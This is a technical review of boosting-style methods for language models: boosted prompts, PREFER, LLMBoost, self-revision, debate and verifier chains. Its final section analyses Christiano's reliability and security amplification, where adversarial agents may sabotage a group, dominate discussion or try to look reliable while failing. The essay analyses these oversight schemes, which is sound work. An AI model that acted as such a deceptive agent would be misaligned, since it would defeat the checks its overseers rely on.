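AQUA questions have five options, so guessing is right 20% of the time. Curie, the weakest of the three models, lacks the better-than-chance accuracy that boosting builds on. Pitis and colleagues suggest that a model needs some minimum accuracy to write usable worked examples for itself.

It is unclear whether the ranking would hold for current reasoning models, because none of the later works discussed here repeats the three-way comparison on one. GSM8K would be a poor test, since Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, already answers 93% of its questions correctly with a single call.

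### The version without labels

Pitis and colleagues also tried boosting on the test questions themselves, without using the correct answers. This version treats the model's most common answer to a question as correct if at least 80% of its answers agree on multiple-choice tests, or 70% on the others. Among the questions that pass, the method picks those with the least agreement for the next prompt.

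| Test | One prompt | Boosted without labels |
|---|---|---|
| AQUA | 57.0% | 61.7% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| MMLU sample | 70.2% | 68.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 36.8% | 39.0% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 86.5% | 88.6% |

A lower threshold lets in harder questions but also more wrong answers. In one such prompt for GSM8K, two of the eight worked examples were wrong. One was a question about the combined weight of Elijah's two dogs and Kory's one. The model's solution leaves out Kory's 60-pound dog and gives 45 pounds instead of 105. Later calls include this solution as an example to follow. On AQUA, the ensemble's accuracy fell almost one for one with the accuracy of the examples in its prompts.

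Shared factual errors may explain the loss on MMLU. Many of its questions test knowledge, and a model that has learned something false will repeat it, whereas arithmetic slips are more likely to lead to different answers.

Agreement also cannot expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. In one GSM8K run, the method had settled 1,039 of the 1,319 questions by the tenth prompt and stopped making calls on them. It was right on 92% of these and 46% of the other 280. The settled questions therefore included about 83 wrong answers, more than a third of all its mistakes.

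### Reweighting something other than examples

A prompt with eight worked examples has no natural way to give one question twice the weight of another. Three other methods keep AdaBoost's weights but apply them to something else.

*PromptBoosting* (Hou, O'Connor and colleagues, 2022) classifies texts with a model that fills in a missing word. To judge a film review, for example, it appends "A truly ___ movie" and uses the model's probability for each word in the gap. Each round draws a prompt at random from a pool of ten and learns which word should stand for each class, using the current weights on the training texts. The prompts never change in response to mistakes. Hou and colleagues report that the method matches or beats retraining the whole model.

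*Language models are weak learners* (Manikandan, Jiang and Kolter, 2023) applies AdaBoost to tables, such as records of a wholesaler's customers. A language model turns each record into a short description. In each round, AdaBoost's weights influence which descriptions are sampled, and the model summarises the sample. The summary then serves as the prompt for classifying every record. If its weighted error is no better than chance, the model summarises a new sample instead. On 18 data sets, errors were generally highest with no examples in the prompt, lower with about 15 examples, lower still with one summary, and lowest with boosted summaries. Comparing one summary with boosted summaries does not isolate the effect of reweighting, because boosting also takes a vote among several summaries.

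In *PREFER*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) show the model some of the examples that the last prompt got wrong, with their correct labels, and ask it why the prompt failed on them. The model then writes a new instruction based on its answer. AdaBoost's formulas set the weights of the examples and of the votes.

| Method | What earlier mistakes affect | What each round learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pitis and colleagues | Which questions become worked examples | A set of eight examples |
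| Hou and colleagues | The weight of each training text | Which word stands for each class |
| Manikandan and colleagues | Each record's chance of entering the sample | A written summary |
| PREFER | The weights, and the examples that the model reviews | A new instruction |

PREFER compares refocusing with blind variation, a control in which the model rewords its instruction without seeing any mistakes. The weighting and voting stay much the same. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Each task had 50 labelled training examples.

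| Task | One prompt | Reworded prompts | Prompts written from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 0.587 | 0.580 | 0.647 |
| MNLI (inference) | 0.660 | 0.746 | 0.767 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 0.660 | 0.720 | 0.793 |
| RTE (inference) | 0.720 | 0.659 | 0.753 |
| Ethos (hate speech) | 0.833 | 0.812 | 0.963 |
| Liar (fake news) | 0.535 | 0.572 | 0.744 |
| ArSarcasm (Arabic sarcasm) | 0.511 | 0.569 | 0.739 |

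These gains are larger than those from boosted examples, but much of the improvement may come from explaining the task better. The mistakes show what is labelled as hate speech or sarcasm in a data set, which would help a single prompt too. APO, an earlier method that revises one prompt using its mistakes, scored 0.947 on Ethos when Zhang and colleagues ran it, achieving nearly all of the gain without an ensemble. On Liar it scored 0.658, about halfway between the reworded prompts and PREFER. Its published score on ArSarcasm, 0.873, is well above PREFER's, but it scored only 0.639 in Zhang and colleagues' rerun.

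A more recent method, *ELPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), keeps a record of failures across all the prompts it has tried. It gives the model the most frequently failed questions, together with the prompts that failed on them, and asks for a better prompt. The final answer comes from a vote among several different prompts that did well. Failure tracking is one of three ways ELPO generates prompts, so its overall results do not show how much the tracking contributes.

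### Boosted descriptions of images

*AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (Jin, Sung and colleagues, 2026) applies AdaBoost to models that match images with text. Such a model classifies a photo by comparing it with a description of each class, such as "beagles have large, floppy ears". In each round, the method picks descriptions from a large fixed pool to minimise the weighted error on a few labelled images. If a basset hound's short legs are hidden in a photo, descriptions of its legs may fail. The photo then gains weight, and the next round favours descriptions of other features, such as the dog's wrinkled face.

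With 16 labelled images per class, the method reached 70.3% on average across eleven data sets, compared with 64.4% for the best earlier method that also chooses text prompts. With one image per class, the lead was only about one point.

Small training sets caused a problem because the ensemble soon ran out of informative mistakes to reweight. On a set of car photos with one image per class, it classified nearly all the training images correctly within a few rounds, and test accuracy then stopped improving. Jin and colleagues therefore used randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images in each round, which kept producing new mistakes.

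With four copies per image in each round, going from one round to 50 raised the average accuracy from 70.1% to 73.4% on ten of the data sets. But 50 rounds also see more copies than one round does. For a fairer comparison, Jin and colleagues fixed the total at 200 copies per image:

| Tested on | One round, 200 copies | 50 rounds, 4 copies each |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose the descriptions | 74.4% | 73.4% |
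| Five larger models | 81.5% | 82.2% |
| Four still larger models | 83.1% | 84.5% |

On the original model, a single round without refocusing outperformed boosting. Boosting scored higher only when other models used the same descriptions. Descriptions that correct many different mistakes may depend less on one model's quirks, but the gains of 0.7 and 1.4 points are modest.

### Training the next model on mistakes

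Developers who can train the model can use more than prompts. *LLMBOOST* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) arranges several language models in a chain. Wherever one model predicts the wrong next word during training, the loss pushes its successor to prefer the right word over that wrong one. The successor also receives the earlier model's internal activations, and at the end the method combines the models' scores for each possible next word.

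| Four arithmetic tests (average) | One model | Vote of two | Boosted chain of two | Vote of three | Boosted chain of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 69.8% | 71.5% | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.5% | 78.0% | 80.2% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

For both models, the chains beat the votes of the same size, but the training target isn't the only difference between them, because the successors can also use their predecessors' internal activations. A single Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, as many as the chain of two has in total, scored 80.1%. Chen and colleagues prove that adding a model reduces the expected squared error if its vote is small enough and its corrections approximate the remaining error closely enough. The proof assumes the second condition, which plays the same role as the edge in ordinary boosting.

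Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, use refocusing to improve a single model, with no vote at the end. In each round:

1. The current model answers every training question several times, and a checker keeps the right answers.
2. The questions without a right answer go to an outside labeller, who may be wrong most of the time.
3. The next model trains on the right answers from step 1 and everything the labeller returns, mistakes included.

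Their theorem requires the labeller to answer at least a fraction β of any questions it receives correctly. In an idealised setting where the model can fit its training data perfectly, the error falls below any chosen level after enough rounds. For 7,000 questions, β = 0.1 and a target error of 1%, the theorem's formulas give 74 rounds with 175 answers per question in each round, if the labeller's answers carry a total training weight of 0.01.

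The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and directly tested the value of refocusing. In the control condition, the labeller received the same number of randomly chosen questions instead of the failed ones. Labeller A returned every right answer it found to a question, or one wrong answer if it found none. Labeller B mixed right answers with an equal number of wrong ones. All the models trained for five rounds.

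| Task | Labeller | Training accuracy: random / failed questions | Test accuracy: random / failed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | A | 54.2% / 57.4% | 42.0% / 44.6% |
| GSM8K | B | 50.9% / 54.4% | 42.6% / 43.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | A | 59.9% / 69.0% | 33.4% / 32.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | B | 55.6% / 65.8% | 31.8% / 31.6% |

Focusing on failed questions always raised training accuracy, by up to ten points on MBPP, but test accuracy improved only on GSM8K. Amin and colleagues suggest that the MBPP training set, with fewer than 400 problems, was too small for the improvement to carry over to new problems.

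### Questions that stay unsolved

Pitis and colleagues leave out questions that the model has never solved because each example in the prompt needs a correct solution. If each call has a 1% chance of solving a question, the chance of at least one right answer is 10% after ten calls and 63% after 100. Such a question may enter a prompt late in the process or never.

On multiple-choice tests, a right answer may also be a lucky guess. Guessing among five options gives at least one right answer in ten attempts 89% of the time. The rule favours questions with few right answers, so it may select solutions that reach the right letter through faulty reasoning.

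PREFER can learn from a question that no prompt has solved, because it shows the model the correct label and asks what went wrong. The image method has a fixed pool of descriptions, so it cannot solve a case that no combination of them classifies correctly. Amin and colleagues expect a similar problem with human labellers, who answer the easiest questions first and whose success rate may drop sharply on the rest. Labellers could do better if they could edit an improved model's nearly correct answers.

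### Wrong labels and flawed questions

Selecting hard questions also selects questions with wrong labels. Suppose four of 200 training labels are wrong, and the model matches each wrong label at least once. The model usually gives the true answer to these questions and is marked wrong, so they look like some of the hardest, and all four may end up in the pool of 24. A prompt with eight examples from that pool would then contain 1.3 wrong labels on average, compared with 0.16 if the examples were drawn at random from all 200 questions.

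Badly written questions can look hard too. When Pitis and colleagues listed the AQUA test questions on which the model's answers agreed least, they found some that were ambiguous or misspelled, and one that consisted of seven numbers and no question. Jin and colleagues likewise warn that their method may give too much weight to noisy or unusual images.

### The cost of building in sequence

Pitis and colleagues' method needs about 18,000 answers, in nine successive batches, to build ten prompts from 200 training questions. PREFER needs 102 calls per step with 50 training examples, and its performance on Ethos peaked after two or three steps. PromptBoosting avoids most of these calls by running the model once per text for each of its ten prompts and storing the results, so further rounds of boosting require no new calls.

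Building boosted prompts in sequence need not slow down the answers to new questions, because all 100 calls can run at the same time once the prompts exist. LLMBoost's models depend on one another when answering, but each can start as soon as the first layers of its predecessor have finished. In Chen and colleagues' test, LLMBoost took 13.75 seconds with two models on two processors, compared with 22.61 seconds for a vote.

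When calls run at the same time, one call's mistakes cannot affect another. The labelled questions determine the prompts in advance, so if the first 50 answers to a new question are wrong, the prompts for the next 50 do not change.

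## What can guide refocusing when the right answers are unknown?

To improve its later calls, a system needs some sign that its earlier answers are wrong. The label provides that sign on a training question, but on a new question the system has only its earlier answers, and producing more answers may not help. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an artificial task in which every possible answer is right except one, and the model picks each with equal probability. The samples look the same whichever answer is wrong, so even an unlimited number cannot show which answer to avoid.

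### Disagreement between calls

If two calls give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, both may be right or both wrong. Suppose the right answer to each of two questions is "yes", and a model answers each question ten times:

| | Answers | Majority | Do the calls disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 6 yes, 4 no | right | yes |
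| Question 2 | 10 no | wrong | no |

A system that concentrates on disagreements would use its extra calls on question 1, where the vote is already right, and leave the mistake on question 2 uncorrected. With two possible answers and a success probability of q, two calls disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 9.5% both when q is 0.95 and when it is 0.05, so disagreement cannot distinguish questions the model nearly always gets right from those it nearly always gets wrong. Unanimous mistakes occurred in both the contract experiment and the label-free version of boosted prompts.

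Agreement is still useful for choosing an answer. Sunkaraneni and colleagues drew eight answers per problem from a small model on GSM-Plus, a set of school-level word problems. A single answer was right 49.1% of the time and the majority answer 66.9% of the time, while 83.6% of the problems had at least one right answer. Voting therefore achieved about half of the gain possible from choosing among the eight answers.

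### A second look by the same model

A review adds information only if its mistakes differ from those of the original answer. A model that has learned something false will probably approve an answer that relies on it.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models answer questions and then revise their answers without any new evidence. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests causal reasoning. A revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one:

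| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | +6.5 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 213 of 805 (26.5%) | 49 of 1,441 (3.4%) | +7.3 points |
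| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | −1.1 points |

Each Llama model corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones but still lost accuracy, because it had over eight times as many right answers as wrong ones. To break even, it needed to keep that share to 4.2% or less. A more accurate model therefore needs more reliable reviews to avoid losing accuracy.

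The large gain for Llama-3.1-8B may have little to do with finding mistakes. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), the same model answers 74% of GSM8K questions correctly in a single call, compared with 43% after revision in Zhang's set-up. Zhang's first prompt probably worked badly, and the revision gave the model a second attempt.

Zhang also tested five instructions for revising the same first answers on BoolQ, using 11 models. Average accuracy fell with all five. A neutral instruction did the least harm. More forceful instructions to change the answer increased the number of correct answers made wrong by more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

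Revising only some answers can work better than revising all of them. Zhang trained classifiers to predict, from features such as the model's confidence in its first answer, whether a revision would help. Revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on Corr2Cause, however, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and revising selectively produced none of this gain. The classifiers also need labelled examples for training. Zhang calls the results exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every evaluation was independent of the training.

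A model may also overlook a mistake in its own answer that it would notice in an answer from another source. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites experiments by Tsui (2025) with 14 open models. On average, 64.5% of the models' own errors remained after self-checking, although the models caught the same errors when they came from an external source.

### Debate among copies

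In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. After the last round, they vote. To find out what the debate adds, Choi and colleagues compared it with a vote on the first answers, using five copies of a model and averaging the results over seven tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 72.1% | 62.0% |
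| Vote of five without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, each copy reads all the answers | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, each copy reads all the answers | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, one central copy combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

For Qwen, the vote's lead over a two-round debate comes entirely from an arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote led even without the arithmetic test, by 69.7% to 67.2%.

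Choi and colleagues explain the results with a simple model of debate. Each copy has points for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its points. After each round, it adds one point to an answer for each copy that gave that answer. Suppose each of five copies starts with six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one. On average, three of the five copies give the right answer, so a copy that reads all five will have, on average, nine of its 15 points on the right answer. The expected share is still 60% and stays there in every later round. Individual copies may move towards the right answer or away from it, but on average the debate does not improve them.

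This model assumes that a copy only counts answers and gives no extra weight to better arguments. Choi and colleagues report that debate improves when correct answers have more influence on the other copies. To give correct answers more influence on a new question, a system needs some way to recognise them.

### Producing a right answer and recognising it

Sunkaraneni and colleagues separate coverage from "identifiability", which is whether the available evidence distinguishes a right answer from the wrong ones. They study two kinds of selector. A critic accepts or rejects a single answer, while a comparator picks one of two. When one answer is right and the other wrong, the comparator picks the right one with probability at least ½ + σ. The comparator edge, σ, resembles the edge of a weak learner.

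Their procedure combines the two selectors:

1. Draw k answers.
2. Make m critic calls on each answer and drop every answer that a critic rejects.
3. Compare each remaining pair r times and let the majority decide which answer wins.
4. Return the answer that wins the most pairs.

Suppose critics never reject a right answer, and each critic call rejects a wrong answer with probability at least β. Then

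chance of failure ≤ chance that none of the k answers is right + k²(1 − β)^m e^(−2rσ²).

The factor (1 − β)^m limits the chance that a wrong answer survives the critics, and e^(−2rσ²) limits the chance that it then beats a right one. This could happen in at most k² pairs. With eight answers and no critics, bringing the selection term below 1% takes 439 comparisons per pair if σ is 0.1 and 29 if σ is 0.4.

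The bound assumes that repeated critic calls on the same answer are independent, as are repeated comparisons of the same pair. Fresh calls may come close to this. The bound also requires an edge of at least σ on every pair, which is harder to satisfy. Suppose a comparator is right with probability 0.9 on three quarters of the pairs and 0.3 on the rest. A single comparison is right 75% of the time. A majority vote over a very large number of comparisons per pair would be no more accurate, because it would almost always be wrong on the remaining quarter.

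### Selecting software patches

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested the procedure on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues in which hidden tests decide whether a patch is correct. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote eight patches for each issue. A single attempt in a separate run solved 67.0% of the issues, and a random choice among the eight patches would solve 68.4%. At least one of the eight patches was correct for 79.0% of the issues, and the selected patch was correct for 76.4%. Selection therefore achieved at least three quarters of the possible gain over either baseline.

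More comparisons made little difference. Without critics, the solve rate was 75.5% with one comparison per pair, 76.2% with three and 75.9% with 15. We would expect this if the comparator is consistently wrong on some pairs. For 105 of the 118 unsolved issues, none of the eight patches was correct, so better selection could have solved at most 13 more. Doubling the patches to 16 raised coverage, the share of issues with at least one correct patch, only to 79.2%.

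Results on other tasks varied. The table compares learned selection with a simple rule that needs no model as a judge:

| Task | Model that produced the answers | One attempt | Simple rule | Learned selection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 70.0% (patch most similar to the others) | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% (patch most similar to the others) | 61.0% | 74.8% |
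| MATH, two hardest levels | Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 58.6% (majority vote) | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| GSM-Plus | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1% | 66.9% (majority vote) | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.2% | 75.2% (public tests) | 75.2% | 81.0% |

For Gemma's patches, the comparator did worse than both the similarity rule and always choosing the shortest patch (62.8%). On CommonGen, a writing task scored by whether the text covers all the required concepts, selection lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%, because the comparator's preferences did not match that criterion.

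The two mathematics results may come partly from the judge solving the problems itself. The judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was from a newer generation than the models that wrote the answers, and on MATH it generated about 34 times as much text as they did. On GPT-5.4 nano's patches, by contrast, judging accounted for only 2.8% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Critics had trouble telling answers apart. On GSM-Plus, choosing answers by critic score alone gave 62.8% accuracy, lower than the majority vote, and several answers tied for the best score on 93% of the problems. On software patches, a critic based on Qwen3.6-27B accepted 94% of the correct patches and 96% of the incorrect ones, so its approval was no evidence that a patch worked.

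Giving the comparator more evidence helped. When it could read the code repository as well as the patches, its edge rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the share of issues solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6% with the same eight patches to choose from. Direct checks can make a learned judge unnecessary. On LiveCodeBench, running the public tests worked as well as the whole selection procedure. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, a program that checks plans matched the procedure's 99.0% success rate using about a sixth of the tokens.

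### Verifiers in a chain

Some systems return an answer only if several verifier calls all accept it. If the calls err independently, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the same factor, so the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of calls. Han analyzes the case where the errors are correlated.

Let α be the probability that a verifier call accepts a given wrong answer. It varies because some mistakes are easier to spot than others. Suppose for now that the verifier always accepts right answers, and that a share p of all answers is right. Among the answers that pass k calls, the share that is right is

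p / (p + (1 − p) × E[α^k]).

Han compares this with the independence formula for p = 0.5, an average α of 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer:

| Verifier calls | Accepted answers right, if calls were independent | Accepted answers right, with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

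When a chain calls the same verifier repeatedly, the mistakes that pass the early calls are mostly ones that verifier tends to accept, so each further call catches a smaller share of those that remain. A boosting algorithm would instead train the next verifier on these surviving mistakes.

Mistakes that the verifier never catches limit accuracy, however many calls the system makes. If half of all answers are right and the verifier always accepts 10% of the wrong ones, at most 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) = 91% of the accepted answers will be right.

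Extra calls can lower accuracy if the verifier sometimes rejects right answers. In one of Han's examples, a call accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The accuracy of the accepted answers peaks at 78.7% with five calls and falls to 62.3% with 20. Some wrong answers in this example are almost certain to pass every call, but few right ones are, so a long chain of calls eventually rejects right answers faster than wrong ones.

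Han has tested the theory only on simulated data. Two verdicts per answer on a set of known wrong answers are enough to estimate the correlation, provided the answers come from the model that the verifier will check. The ceiling is much harder to measure. With five verdicts per answer, a simulated verifier with a ceiling of 91% looked almost the same as one with no ceiling below 100%. When the correlation is high, Han recommends using a different kind of check, such as a tool or another model family, instead of calling the same verifier more times.

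### Training a verifier on labelled steps

A verifier can also learn from labelled mistakes before it faces new questions. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a system that builds a solution step by step. A generator proposes the next step, and a learned verifier accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the generator tries again. If no proposal passes within a set number of tries, the system answers "I don't know".

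During training, an expert checks the proposed steps. The verifier makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a wrong step and a completeness mistake when it rejects a right one. Avoiding all soundness mistakes can require many completeness mistakes. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 possible solutions is wrong and the verifier has to learn which. If it must never accept the wrong one, it may have to reject all 1,023 right solutions first. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept every solution until the expert points out the wrong one, and it makes no other mistakes.

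Balcan and colleagues' main guarantee requires that some verifier in the class available to the learner always agrees with the expert. The generator must also propose a correct next step with probability at least α on a share γ of the problems. (This α is unrelated to Han's.) With enough training problems, the finished system gives a wrong solution on at most a small share ε_s of new problems from the same source. It answers "I don't know" on at most a share 1 − γ of them, plus a small allowance for the verifier's errors.

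If α is 0.3 and a solution has 20 steps, a single pass may have only about a 3 in 100 billion chance of getting every step right. With a perfect verifier, allowing up to 26 tries per step is enough to find a complete solution at least 99% of the time. Several generators can share the work, as long as at least one of them has a probability α of being right at each step.

The guarantee allows the generator to change its proposals in response to earlier verdicts, but it requires only that the probability of a right step stays at or above α as long as all the verdicts have been correct. The proven gain therefore comes from retrying and filtering, and the theorem does not show that refocusing adds anything.

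The verifier needs to train on the sequences that its own verdicts produce. If it wrongly rejects a correct step, the generator may respond by proposing an unusual wrong one. Transcripts made with a perfect verifier never contain this situation, because a perfect verifier never rejects a correct step. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which a verifier trained only on such transcripts must either reject correct steps often or make many more soundness errors, in which it accepts wrong steps, than an interactively trained verifier would. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the rate of soundness errors in the second case is higher by a factor proportional to the VC dimension of the verifier class.

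### From rejecting an answer to changing the next one

Votes and comparisons can only select among existing answers. When a comparator picks between two wrong answers, its choice does not show that both are wrong. Disagreement can show which questions deserve more calls, but not which answer those calls should avoid. Self-revision and debate change later answers, but they cannot reliably identify which answers need changing.

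Refocusing requires a signal that can reject every answer produced so far. Tests, plan checkers, step verifiers, and critics that reject wrong answers clearly more often than right ones can all provide it. A failed test can also show which input causes the failure, and a step verifier shows how much of a solution the next call can keep.

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer X 60% of the time, the right answer 10% of the time and other wrong answers 30% of the time. A fresh call is right with probability 0.1. If a verifier rejects X and the next call excludes it without changing the proportions among the other answers, that call is right with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. But if X were the right answer and the verifier rejected it, a call that excluded X could not succeed, while a fresh call would be right 60% of the time. False rejections therefore do more damage when a system refocuses than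 when it makes a fresh call.

The SWE-bench results do not show how much refocusing would help, because Sunkaraneni and colleagues drew all eight patches independently before judging any of them. A direct test would give two systems the same rejected patches and the same number of further calls, but show only one of them the reasons for rejection.

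## What would refocusing add to reliability amplification?

In October 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a solution to the problem of reliability amplification that relies on fresh draws and a vote. Refocusing could improve on the vote when failures follow a pattern, if an overseer can detect them and another prompt or way of dividing the task avoids them. Refocusing cannot help if failures are purely random, and it may do harm if a failing agent is trying to look reliable.

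### Three agents and a vote

Christiano describes an agent by its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. He assumes a random process that usually produces a benign policy. In the simplest case, each draw gives an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. The task is to build a policy of similar capability that fails with probability far below ε.

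For a single decision, he proposes these steps:

1. Draw three agents from the process.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Let each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three agents are aligned, so is the action. Two or more are adversarial with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, the error of a majority vote of three independent voters, and Christiano treats this case as lost. Exactly one is adversarial with probability 3ε(1 − ε)². If w is the chance that this agent's proposal then wins,

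chance of failure ≤ 3ε(1 − ε)²w + 3ε² − 2ε³.

For ε = 1%, this gives:

| Chance that a lone adversary's proposal wins (w) | Chance of failure, at most |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (a random pick) | 1.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.62% |
| 0.05 | 0.18% |
| 0 | 0.03% |

The last row shows the fall from ε to the order of ε², which Christiano considered the best case. He thought a constant-factor reduction was more likely, because aligned agents will sometimes fail to agree or to spot a bad proposal.

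Even a small advantage could be enough if the votes are nested, so that each "agent" in a vote is itself the result of an earlier vote. If the agents recognise bad proposals equally well at every level, ten levels of nesting at w = 0.2 would reduce the failure probability from 1% to about 0.0065%, but would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 agents. Schapire's nested votes also build on a small advantage, but he chooses each new training distribution by looking at earlier mistakes, while Christiano draws all his agents from the same process.

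### Why repeated amplification needs it

Christiano wanted reliability amplification to offset the higher chance of failure that comes with capability amplification, which uses many calls to a weak policy to implement a stronger one. To find out whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, for example, an agent can ask copies of itself how much of each dissolves in a litre and compare the answers. If a task takes ten calls, each call fails with probability 1%, and any failure spoils the result, the whole task fails almost 10% of the time. Repeating the process makes failure nearly certain.

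Suppose each capability step multiplies the failure probability by ten and each reliability step turns ε into 3ε². A reliability step followed by a capability step then turns ε into 30ε². Starting from 1%, the failure probability falls to 0.3% after one such round and 0.027% after two. Starting from 5%, it rises to 7.5% after one round. The best case therefore works only if the first policy is already reliable enough, which here means it fails less than 3.3% of the time.

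With w = 0.2, a reliability step removes only about 40% of failures, so it takes five such steps to offset one capability step. Each reliability step also lowers capability, since agents that spend time arguing have less time to think. Christiano considered it plausible, but far from certain, that the capability steps would add more capability than the reliability steps remove.

### Agreement and balanced ability

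In ordinary redundant computation, all the working copies agree on a single right answer, but Christiano's agents may have many acceptable answers. In his example, a policy picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers cannot recognise one another's answers as good, nothing distinguishes the bad answer, and no procedure can bring the failure probability below 1%.

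This is harder when the agents must make a series of decisions. Three aligned agents may propose three different first actions, each part of a different plan. Choosing one action commits the group to a plan that only one agent understands, and if that agent fails later, the others can't continue its work. Christiano therefore requires the agents to develop a shared plan that any of them could carry on.

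He also requires the agents to have roughly equal ability, because a malicious superintelligence could dominate a discussion with two humans. The probability that at least one of three agents is adversarial is about 3ε, so adding agents gives a very capable adversary more chances to take part. It could steer the group towards failures too subtle for the others to anticipate.

### Identical agents and bad inputs

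One reader objected in the comments that the mechanism relies on independence, since combining three identical agents isn't useful. Another pointed out that the scheme seems to need a small failure probability on every input. On a question where an agent usually fails, voting makes failure more likely. Christiano replied that a "benign" policy has to be benign for all inputs, and referred to a separate problem, security amplification, for policies that fail on a small fraction of inputs.

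His definition puts the randomness in the draw of the policy, so three votes can fail independently only if each comes from a separate draw. For a language model, that draw may take place during training. If training produces an adversarial network with probability ε, three calls to the trained network all depend on the same draw, and voting leaves the failure probability at ε. Independent draws would require three separately trained networks, which may still share failures if they learn from the same data.

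In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses copies of himself to illustrate the two problems. Suppose that once in a million days he feels an irresistible urge to destroy the world. A large ensemble of copies is very unlikely to contain more than one with this urge on the same day, so the others can stop that copy. But a clever argument might persuade him to sabotage the project, and the same argument shown to ten copies would persuade all ten. He calls such a situation an attack.

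He measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the policy behave badly, and wants each step of security amplification to multiply that difficulty. His proposed method, meta-execution, divides an input into small parts so that no agent sees it whole. He later added a note that meta-execution clearly cannot work on its own.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal in his *Alignment Newsletter*, describes another option, in which the agent words each subquestion in many ways and picks one wording at random. This could turn an attack into a random failure that voting can correct. If one wording in ten triggers the failure, a single call fails 10% of the time. A vote of three calls, each with a freshly picked wording, fails 2.8% of the time, and a vote of nine about 0.09%. If six in ten trigger it, voting raises the failure rate from 60% for a single call to 65% for a vote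 of three.

### When every input carries the same small risk

Christiano's proposal does not use boosting, so we can only infer from how the two methods work whether refocusing would improve it. The answer depends on why the agents fail.

Suppose each fresh call fails with probability 1% on every input, independently of the others. The same-question correlation is then zero, so a fresh call keeps its full edge of 0.49 under AdaBoost's new weights. A prompt built from the first call's failures would be no more useful than one built from randomly chosen inputs, because every input is equally likely to cause a failure.

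Voting is enough here, since the calls meet both of Condorcet's conditions.

A signal that detects failures is still valuable. With a perfect check, the system can make a second call only if the first one fails. Both calls fail with probability 0.01%, compared with 0.03% for a vote of three, and the system makes an average of 1.01 calls instead of three. But this gain comes from retrying, and the second call can use the same prompt as the first.

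### When failures belong to particular inputs

Now suppose the policy fails with probability 0.1% on 99% of inputs and 90% on the remaining 1%. A single call again fails about 1% of the time. A vote of three fails 0.97% of the time, which is hardly better, because it fails even more often than a single call on the hard 1% of inputs.

About 90% of the failures are on hard inputs, so an overseer who collects failures will mostly find these. Suppose the developer uses them to write a prompt that fails on 20% of the hard inputs and 1% of the easy ones:

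| Prompt | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | One call | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 90% | 1.00% | 0.97% |
| Written from failures | 1% | 20% | 1.19% | 0.13% |

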